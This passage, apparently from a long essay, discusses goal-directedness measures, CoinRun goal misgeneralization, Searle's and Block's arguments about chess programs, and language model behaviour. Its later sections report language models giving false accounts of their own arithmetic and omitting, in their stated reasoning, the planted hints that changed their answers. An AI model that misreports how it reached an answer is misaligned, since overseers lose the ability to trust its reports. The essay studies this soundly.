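For the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 6.85, so the path is e^6.85 ≈ 940 times as likely under the agent explanations, and 940/941 is 99.9%. The path to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent's path because simple reactions would hardly ever lead there.

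Langosco and colleagues applied the method to grid paths they had constructed to resemble different kinds of failure. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, the same as for a path to the goal's new location. For a path from a program that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The method can therefore distinguish a program with the wrong goal from one with no goal. The researchers did not apply it to the CoinRun agent, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

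The result depends heavily on which explanations are considered. One of the triangle's paths heads for one balloon and then turns towards another, and its device score is 64.49. If every agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent score is 92.14 and the path looks like a device's. If agents may switch goals, the agent score is 30.30 and the path looks like an agent's. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe their probability as subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge.

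### Whether the program would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a method like Orseau's considers only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly count a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe as an agent that blocks water. They propose instead that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change the price if its customers began to care less about price, but the rock is not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

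Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and trying to go left gets it with 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, these numbers swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice and now tries to go left passes the test.

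A further experiment tests whether the mouse wants to reach a position for its own sake or only to get the cheese. Suppose the experimenters arrange things so that whether the mouse gets the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a program by reinforcement learning as an agent, but not the trained program, because it generally won't adapt once training stops.

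On this view the CoinRun program is not really an agent, although the other method gave a probability of 0.9999 to a path much like its own. The training process does seem to qualify as one, because when some of the training coins were moved, it produced a program that goes for the coin. It is sensible to separate the training, which aimed at the coin, from the program it produced, which tended to run right. But this leaves the trained program without a goal, and people usually want to predict the trained program.

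Chess programs with a tree search are different. If someone changed how knights move in the rules that Stockfish's search uses, the search would take this into account on the next move. Leela's network, playing without a search, would presumably still prefer moves that suit ordinary chess.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the adaptation test because its result can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. The test identifies an agent in one diagram of the mouse example but not in another that describes the same situation. It also gives only a yes or no answer. The paper instead measures how useful a goal is for predicting behaviour, which follows Dennett more closely.

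Their measure compares the system with imaginary players that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence, β, and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision between n actions, such a player takes each action with a probability p proportional to e^(β × expected value of the action). If β is 0, it acts at random, and if β is very large, it almost always takes the best action. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

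MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)],

where the average is over the actions that the system really takes. In words, it is how much better the best-fitting player predicts those actions than chance does.

Suppose a mouse can see cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting player also does so 80% of the time, and the score is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19.

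A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases.

We can use the same formula for a miniature CoinRun, in which a mouse has learned to go right every time.

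| Where the cheese is | MEG for "get the cheese" | MEG for "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right at random | 0 | 0.69 |

The two goals have the same score as long as the cheese is always on the right. When the cheese moves, the mouse runs towards it only half the time, so the goal of getting the cheese doesn't help predict what the mouse will do. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the situation as a limitation. They suggest that deliberately changing a system's surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, may separate its true goals from those that happen to fit its behaviour.

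Even when a program does exactly what its designers want, a different goal can predict its behavior better than the one they intended. MacDermott and colleagues tested programs that were optimal at reaching a target area on a grid with a cliff. The true goal scored 37.8 when the target was one square but only 18.9 when it was four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. They also had a computer search for the goal that best predicted each program's behavior, and this goal scored between 32 and 36 whatever the target's size. The programs always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal than the real one described them better.

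### What a move was for

A program that pursues a goal also causes many effects unrelated to that goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates the effects a system aims at from its side effects. Roughly, a system intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting as it did. To test this, we suppose that the effect would have happened whatever the system did, and check whether some other action would then have been at least as good.

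We can use this to test whether Deep Blue played 37.Be4 in order to stop Black's pawn on e5, a question Nunn's chess explanation left open. Suppose we change the rules so that this pawn can't advance whatever White plays. If the search then scores 37.Qb6 at least as high as 37.Be4, the program played the bishop move in order to stop the pawn. The move also emptied the bishop's old square. If we instead guaranteed that this square would be empty whatever White played, 37.Qb6 would probably not score any better, so emptying the square would count as a side effect. Anyone could try this on a modern program that prefers 37.Be4.

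Ward and colleagues built on an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which they think gives the wrong answer in some cases. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and the user either watches or falls asleep. The algorithm would do best if the user fell asleep, but it can't influence whether that happens. On the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user's watching only when the user falls asleep, because that is the best outcome. Ward and colleagues say this is backwards. They instead base their definition on the outcomes that gave the algorithm a reason to act.

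We can use the definition to identify a system's intentions only if we know its goal. A chess program's evaluation function specifies its goal, but the CoinRun agent has no equivalent. If the agent's goal is the coin, it ran right in order to get the coin, but if its goal is the right-hand end of the level, any coin it picked up on the way was a side effect.

### A goal for every deterministic program

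These measures have the same problem as the lectern that can be described as wanting to stay where it is. A pseudo-random number generator can be described as wanting to print exactly the digits it prints. MacDermott and colleagues admit that every deterministic program gets the maximum MEG if the goals may be about its own actions. They reply that one should consider only goals about something else, such as positions on a board. They also mention penalising complicated goals as a remedy.

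Both remedies rule out the number generator's supposed goal, since its digits are its actions and a list of them is very long, but neither removes the ambiguity in CoinRun, where "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both short and both about the game. The first remedy also requires someone to choose what to measure, and a program strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure will get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal and doesn't show that there is none.

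*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a more general result. It describes a system as if it were trying to make some event happen at least once in the environment it "believes" it is in, which need not be the real one. Every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. The paper also proves that for any deterministic program, some combination of goal and beliefs makes the program's behaviour the only best way to act, and that this is not true of any non-deterministic system.

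But a program usually has many such descriptions, even for an observer who knows how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. The CoinRun agent may aim to go right, or it may want the coin and be convinced, whatever is on the screen, that the coin is further to the right. Passing through the wall is consistent with both descriptions, so more test levels of this kind would not decide between them. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength of their approach, because they think an observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it. They claim only that a system with such a description acts as if it were an agent, not that it truly is one.

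The triangle on the grid shows why this caution makes sense. The experimenters chose its moves themselves, without a program, yet the method gave a 99.9% probability that it was an agent heading for the magenta balloon. The goal was the experimenters', not the triangle's. Dennett's puppets raise the same difficulty, and it applies even more to understanding and feeling, because the formulas don't depend on whether the system understands what a balloon is or feels anything when it reaches one.

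### Measuring current systems

Researchers have begun to apply such measures to language models, the programs behind chatbots. When a model fails at a task, it is hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or didn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. These models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may do better.

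*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes like those used on AlphaZero. Its agent coped well when the environment changed without becoming harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant things that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An agent like this may seem to pursue its goal perfectly until something similar to the goal appears nearby, much like the maze agent that preferred the yellow gem.

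*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds technical and conceptual problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and says that researchers looking for goals inside a network have trouble settling what would count as one. The claim about measurement seems right if "objectively" means without choosing any variables or alternative explanations, and Orseau, MacDermott and McGregor largely concede it. But some attributions are still better than others. "Reach the wall" and "move right" fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well until the wall became permeable, but not afterwards.

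## Searle's chess room: whether a program that plays well understands the game

A strong chess program would score well on most of these measures if its goal were winning. But the measures depend only on what a program does or would do, and many people, including John Searle, would still deny that it understands chess. In 1999, Searle reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was thinking. Searle answered that Kasparov had literally been playing chess and that nothing remotely like this had happened inside Deep Blue.

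Searle imagines a man who can't play chess, locked in a room with a book of rules for manipulating symbols. People outside pass him symbols that represent chess positions, and he follows the rules to choose symbols to pass back, which represent moves. He doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. If the book is good enough, he will win games and the people outside will think he is a good player, even though he understands nothing about chess.

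The chess room is a version of the Chinese room from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for its characters. Searle uses both to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Turing had the basic idea much earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, in 1948 he wrote a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play.

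Searle's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program only manipulates symbols by formal rules, which don't depend on what the symbols mean.
2. The man carries out the whole program and does not understand chess.
3. Running the program gives a computer nothing relevant that it doesn't also give the man.
4. So no computer understands chess solely because it runs the program.

The conclusion leaves open the possibility that a machine might understand chess for some other reason. Searle accepts that an artificial machine could in principle be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He also admits that he can't prove a computer isn't conscious, any more than he can prove that his chair isn't. His claim that Deep Blue "does not know anything" therefore goes beyond the chess room argument. It relies on his view that minds depend on specific biological powers, which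 nobody tried to build into Deep Blue.

### The man and the whole room

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books with what philosophers call the systems reply. He argued that the man is only the central processor, a small part of the system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, which includes the program and the enormous number of notes the man would have to make. He pointed out that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

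Deep Blue's 37.Be4 shows why the notes matter. If the man repeated that search by hand, the discovery that the queen move was worse than it looked would be spread over billions of notes. He would never have more than a few of them in mind, so we should expect him not to know what the search had found.

Searle did not mean that anyone could really do this. He answered that the man doesn't understand because he can't get from the symbols to their meaning, and neither can the whole computer. In an earlier answer to the systems reply, Searle had the man memorise all the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and claimed that the man would still understand nothing.

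The man's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole system lacks it too. Searle doesn't rely on that inference, because he thinks the system lacks understanding for the same reason the man does. His opponents reject that reason because they think symbols can have meaning for a system if they are connected in the right way. The man's ignorance can't settle the disagreement, since both sides expect it.

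### Whether chess symbols need anything outside the game

The Chinese word for "horse" stands for animals outside the room, so it seems a system would need some contact with horses to understand the word. Some of Searle's critics therefore suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

A chess bishop is different, because the rules of the game define it completely. Players can replace a lost bishop with a bottle top, or play without a board by calling out their moves. If a program treats a symbol exactly as the rules treat a bishop, it is not obvious what else the symbol would need to mean "bishop".

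Searle's review points out that the computer's symbols could just as well stand for baseball plays or dance steps. This is a serious problem for a language, but much less of one for a game. Suppose two people take turns choosing different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because if we write the numbers in three rows, 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, the sets of three that add up to 15 are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals.

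A player who holds 2 and 6, and whose opponent has taken 7 to stop them, can take 4. The player then threatens to win with either 5 or 9, and the opponent can block only one. Someone who sees this understands an important fact about noughts and crosses, even if they have never heard of the game. So it doesn't matter much that a program's symbols could stand for something else with the same structure.

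This doesn't show that any program understands chess. The person choosing numbers knows that it is a game and wants to win, while Searle's man doesn't even know that he is playing.

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that playing chess requires more than producing legal moves. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* discusses his book *Having Thought*, which distinguishes two kinds of skill. "Mundane" skills include recognising a rook, moving it, and noticing that one's king is in check. "Constitutive" skills are for telling whether what happens on the board agrees with the rules that make the game chess. Players must also be committed to those rules. For example, a bishop should always stay on squares of one colour. If a committed player's only bishop turns up on the other colour, the player will insist on finding out what went wrong, and will give up the game if they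 can't put it right.

Chess programs have something like both kinds of skill, since they keep track of the pieces and most of them reject illegal moves. But they seem to lack the commitment. If a programmer changed the code so that bishops could also move straight ahead, the program would include the new moves in its search and keep playing. By Haugeland's standard, it probably isn't playing chess. A programmer could make it stop whenever it detected an impossible position, but Haugeland would presumably want the program to care about the rules, and it is unclear what would show that it did.

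*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that his account makes such rules correct by definition. On that account, if all cats turned out to be robots, we would have to say that there had never been any cats. The paper allows that this view may be plausible for chess, where changing the rules does change the game.

In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), Dennett notes that the decision to resign or accept a draw connects chess with the world outside. He writes that people do this partly because life is short and there are more important things than chess. A computer can't be bored or embarrassed, so it needs an arbitrary rule or a person to decide for it. But someone who never knew when to resign could still understand the game very well.

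### Perfect play by looking it up

Searle's argument applies to every program, however it works. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes a more limited argument about how a machine produces its answers.

Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a large team lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible and stores the list in the machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and prints its next sentence. It will reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside.

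Block also describes a man called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones has Black against the first and White against the second, and he plays each grandmaster's moves against the other. He seems to play brilliantly and always scores one point out of two, but he is only passing on their moves.

One objection is that the list would be too long, since Block estimates that it would contain around 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

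Such a machine exists for the last part of a chess game. An endgame tablebase lists every position with a small number of pieces and gives the result of perfect play for each. Programmers calculate it by working backwards from positions where the game is over, as Schaeffer's group did for checkers. Complete tables exist for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks the move with the best result, without searching any further ahead or estimating anything.

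Human experts soon struggled against these tables. In 1977 the American grandmaster Walter Browne, with a king and queen, tried to beat a computer that had a king and rook and took its moves from a table calculated by Ken Thompson. Chess players considered this a fairly easy win, but Browne could not manage it within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He studied the ending and succeeded at his second attempt.

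Some seven-piece endings take more than 500 moves to win. For long stretches the moves seem aimless, and strong players often can't say why one move wins and another only draws. The table doesn't help, because it contains only results.

The tablebase is in one way a better example than Block's own. He says that all the intelligence his machine shows is its programmers', since one of them must have thought of each clever reply. Nobody thought of the moves in the tablebase. Its programmers knew the rules and a method for working backwards, but many of the moves are as mysterious to them as to everyone else. So a machine can play perfectly without understanding the game, even when its moves don't come from anyone who understood them.

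Nobody could build such a table for the whole game. The existing tables cover about 4 × 10^14 positions, and Regan cites estimates of between about 9 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^46 legal positions in chess. Even at one position per silicon atom, storing the lower number would take about 4 trillion tonnes of silicon. A table could leave out positions that its own moves never lead to, as the checkers proof did, but nobody has come close to doing this for chess.

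This makes good play better evidence of understanding than Block's example suggests. If a program plays well from any position people set up, it can't be looking up all its moves. It must have a more general method, though the method may have gaps, as KataGo's does for rings of stones. Block considers a similar proposal, which counts sensible behaviour as intelligent only if the machine avoids an explosion in the amount of searching. He answers that anyone who accepts this proposal has accepted his main point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine.

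### Whether brute force is thought

Deep Blue's search was very different from looking up moves in a table, but many people thought it involved no more thinking. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books), Kasparov compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997) that computers don't think but "simply calculate". Yet game 2 looked so human to him that he thought Deep Blue had passed a Turing test for chess, meaning that observers could not tell its play from a person's.

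In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) argues, much as Dennett did about loans of intelligence, that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent themselves. He therefore rejects the usual argument that Deep Blue can't be intelligent because its individual steps aren't, since neurons are presumably no more intelligent than Deep Blue's chips.

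He also distrusts what chess players say about their own thinking. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. The right one "just occurs" to them, and people call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, people would see how laborious they were and call them mechanical.

McDermott considers Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent because it is so narrow. It can't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it has just won. But he says that denying it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

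The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same comparison for the opposite purpose. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a Spokesman-Review report published after the 1996 match, he says he used to believe chess required thought and now realises it doesn't. In his view, one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping. McDermott likens thinking to flying, while Hofstadter likens it to flapping. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right, because they disagree about whether "thinking" refers to what a player achieves or to the way people achieve it.

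In 2007 Dennett went further than McDermott and questioned whether Kasparov's method was so different from Deep Blue's. He argued that, as far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain also searches possibilities on a massive scale and is very good at ignoring unpromising ones. In Dennett's view, saying that Kasparov uses intuition only means that Kasparov doesn't know how he finds his moves.

Dennett is right that calling something intuition doesn't explain it, but he understates the evidence that Deep Blue and Kasparov chose moves differently. He says that Deep Blue, like Kasparov, took calculated risks in deciding what to ignore, but its designers had it examine every sequence of moves to a minimum depth. Its mistakes also depended on how many moves away something was, in a way that a human player's usually don't. This suggests that the two methods differed in important ways, but not that only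 one player was thinking. McDermott believed that grandmasters search differently and still defended the machine.

### What would count as evidence

If understanding chess means playing it well, unusual test positions and games against strong opponents would be enough to show whether a program understands it. By that standard, the seven-piece tablebase would understand its endings better than any grandmaster.

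Block would need to know how the program works. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, though he wishes he could be more specific. He doesn't share Searle's view that no program could be enough. If people built a machine with good general methods of this kind, he says, the intelligence would belong to the machine and not to them. The experiments on Leela's look-ahead and AlphaZero's concepts provide the kind of evidence he would need, but they don't show how much richness is enough.

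Another test is to change the rules. Dennett discusses a proposal by the former world champion Bobby Fischer to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which makes memorised openings almost useless. He doesn't know whether this would hurt people or computers more. It would make no difference to a tablebase, because the endings stay the same. Changing how the knight moves would be a harder test. The tablebase would be wrong about many endings with knights, and although programmers could calculate a new one, the programmers would have adapted, not the tablebase. Stockfish's search would handle the change better than Leela's network, but its evaluation network would still have been trained on ordinary chess.

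For Searle none of this is evidence, because understanding requires a conscious mind. He writes that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of whether it is conscious. We would first have to find out how brains produce consciousness and then check whether the machine has the same power. This makes his view hard to test. It also leads to the same conclusion about a tablebase and Leela, although only Leela uses information about later moves to choose its next move.

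| What understanding requires | Seven-piece tablebase | Stockfish | Leela's network without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good play | Yes, in its endings | Yes | Yes, though it plays less well |
| Rich internal processing (Block) | No | Unclear | Unclear, but there is some evidence |
| Adapting to a new knight move | No | Partly, if someone changes the code | Probably not |
| Commitment to the rules (Haugeland) | No | Probably not | Probably not |
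| Consciousness (Searle) | No | No | No |

The verdict can change during a game. Stockfish can use endgame tables to look up which moves keep a win once few enough pieces are left. People who judge by results would then say that it understands the position perfectly, but Block would say that any intelligence it had used to choose moves is no longer involved.

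## Language models: fixed calculations that give reasons for what they do

Unlike Deep Blue, which could not answer questions about its moves, a language model will give a reason in fluent English for anything it has just written. That reason may have little to do with how the model produced the text.

The calculation is much like the one in Leela's policy network. A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The numbers in the network stay fixed after training, so the same text should always give the same probabilities. Only the choice of token, called sampling, is random.

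A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance there is. If a token has probability p, the program picks it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and there are only three candidates:

| Next word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| sofa | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| roof | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The random choice normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the seed is one more input. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token and needs no seed, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

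### A thousand answers with the randomness turned off

A test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows that this expectation is wrong. The American AI company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

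The cause was the varying load on the server. A busier server handles more requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the rounding, as it probably did for the image generators that Conde and colleagues tested. The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two tokens have almost the same probability, rounding can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that. People usually blame the graphics processor, whose many small units may finish in a different order each time, but a language model's calculation normally avoids any addition whose order depends on which unit finishes first.

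No user can control what other people ask at the same moment, but Thinking Machines Lab made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The fix makes the program slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. So language models can be repeatable if the people running them accept slower answers. That helps an engineer reproduce a strange answer, but it doesn't help anyone know the answer in advance.

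### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model always gives that token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it always gives it 25%, the loss is 1.39.

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted the curve

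L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Suppose that c is 1, b is −0.1 and a small model has a loss of 2. With 10,000 times as much computing, the removable part shrinks to 10,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.40 of its former size, so the forecast is 1.40. (These numbers are invented.) OpenAI's real forecast used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. The company made it shortly after the training run began, and it was very accurate.

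OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, because nobody can tell from a loss of 1.40 whether a model can write a working program. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. In another test, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, whatever the result. Scores on this test had fallen as models got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed it.

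Such surprises are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend. Details of the test also mattered. One research group's models improved steadily on a set of common-sense questions while another's did not, and the two groups had set up the test differently, for example by using different numbers of answer choices.

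The 39% comes from one collection of experiments and may not hold for language models in general. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives more reason for optimism, finding that accuracy on several popular tests follows a predictable curve when forecast directly from the training budget. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports Lourie and colleagues' view that no simple formula covers all tasks, and uses a neural network to make the forecasts instead. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But one of the network's inputs is how the model's accuracy has developed so far, so the method forecasts the rest of a training run from its early results rather than forecasting a model from scratch.

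All of these are forecasts of a statistical pattern. GPT-4 solved 67% of the HumanEval problems, but someone who had predicted exactly that figure would not have known what it would write for any particular problem.

### Asking the program for its reasons

An obvious way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59 and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

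The researchers had also looked inside the network and found a different method. One part of the calculation estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. They found nothing that corresponded to carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add by getting sums right, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Nothing in this training required its explanations to match its method. The explanation is a false account of what the model did, though it is a good account of how to add 36 and 59, much as Nunn's notes are a good account of why Deep Blue's bishop move was strong.

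Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the model calculates each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. But the reasoning may not include everything that affected the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If a model changes its answer because of the hint, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

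Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Models acknowledged hints about what the user believed 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on how one decides whether a passage of reasoning acknowledges the hint. When Young applied three automatic methods for deciding this to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also ran the models through an online service at temperature 0 with a fixed seed to make the results reproducible, but judging by the Feynman test, this may not be enough. An answer could change between the run without the hint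 and the run with it just because the server was busier, and the model would then be right not to mention the hint. Such changes would make the models look less honest than they are, but probably not by much, because only some of them would be to the hinted answer.

Young counted keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. "Suppress" may be too strong, since a final answer normally summarises the reasoning and leaves most of it out. But whatever the cause, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

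*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without artificial hints and looked for contradictions in the models' answers. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and support it with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely reliable.

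Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's written reasoning can reveal a good deal about its misbehaviour even when it is an incomplete or inaccurate record of the calculation. This seems right when the reasoning mentions something suspicious, because people then have something to investigate. Reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

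### Whether the model plans its rhymes

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can look inside it, as they did with Leela's chess moves. Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line comparing the man's hunger to that of "a starving rabbit". The model produces one token at a time, so it could have written most of the line without planning the ending and chosen a rhyme only at the last moment. Anthropic writes that its researchers had expected something like this.

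They found the opposite. They had trained a second network to describe the first one's activity in terms of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these two and strengthening a feature for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line so that they led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, strengthening "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

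Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successful cases.

Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in open models, with mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. Something in the network must represent a later word and cause the model to write it, and it must also affect the words before it. Their simplest test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a".

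Hanna and Ameisen studied five models in detail, all from the Qwen-3 family. Only the largest, with 14 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), reliably wrote "an" when the next word required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Some smaller models had such features too, but they were too weak. Making them five times as strong led those models to get "an" right much more often. In rhyming couplets, however, even the large models often had a rhyme ready in advance, but it did not shape the rest of the line.

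The evidence on smaller models conflicts. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using simpler methods, and found signs of planning even in small ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to read the coming rhyme at the line break, but this worked mainly in larger models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a rhyme word at that point made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts and left the rhyme at the end unchanged.

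Jacopin looked for features differently from Lindsey and colleagues and might have missed the relevant ones. But Jacopin also ran a test that doesn't depend on features, replacing everything the network had calculated at the line break with the corresponding numbers from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. This is good evidence that these models don't store the rhyme at the line break. We can infer little from it about models as large as Claude, and Jacopin does not present it as a refutation.

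So some language models choose a rhyme before they write the line, and others apparently don't. Even for Claude, "plan" may be too strong a word, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time. That looks more like considering two options than like the commitment Bridewell requires of an intention.

### How readily people see a mind

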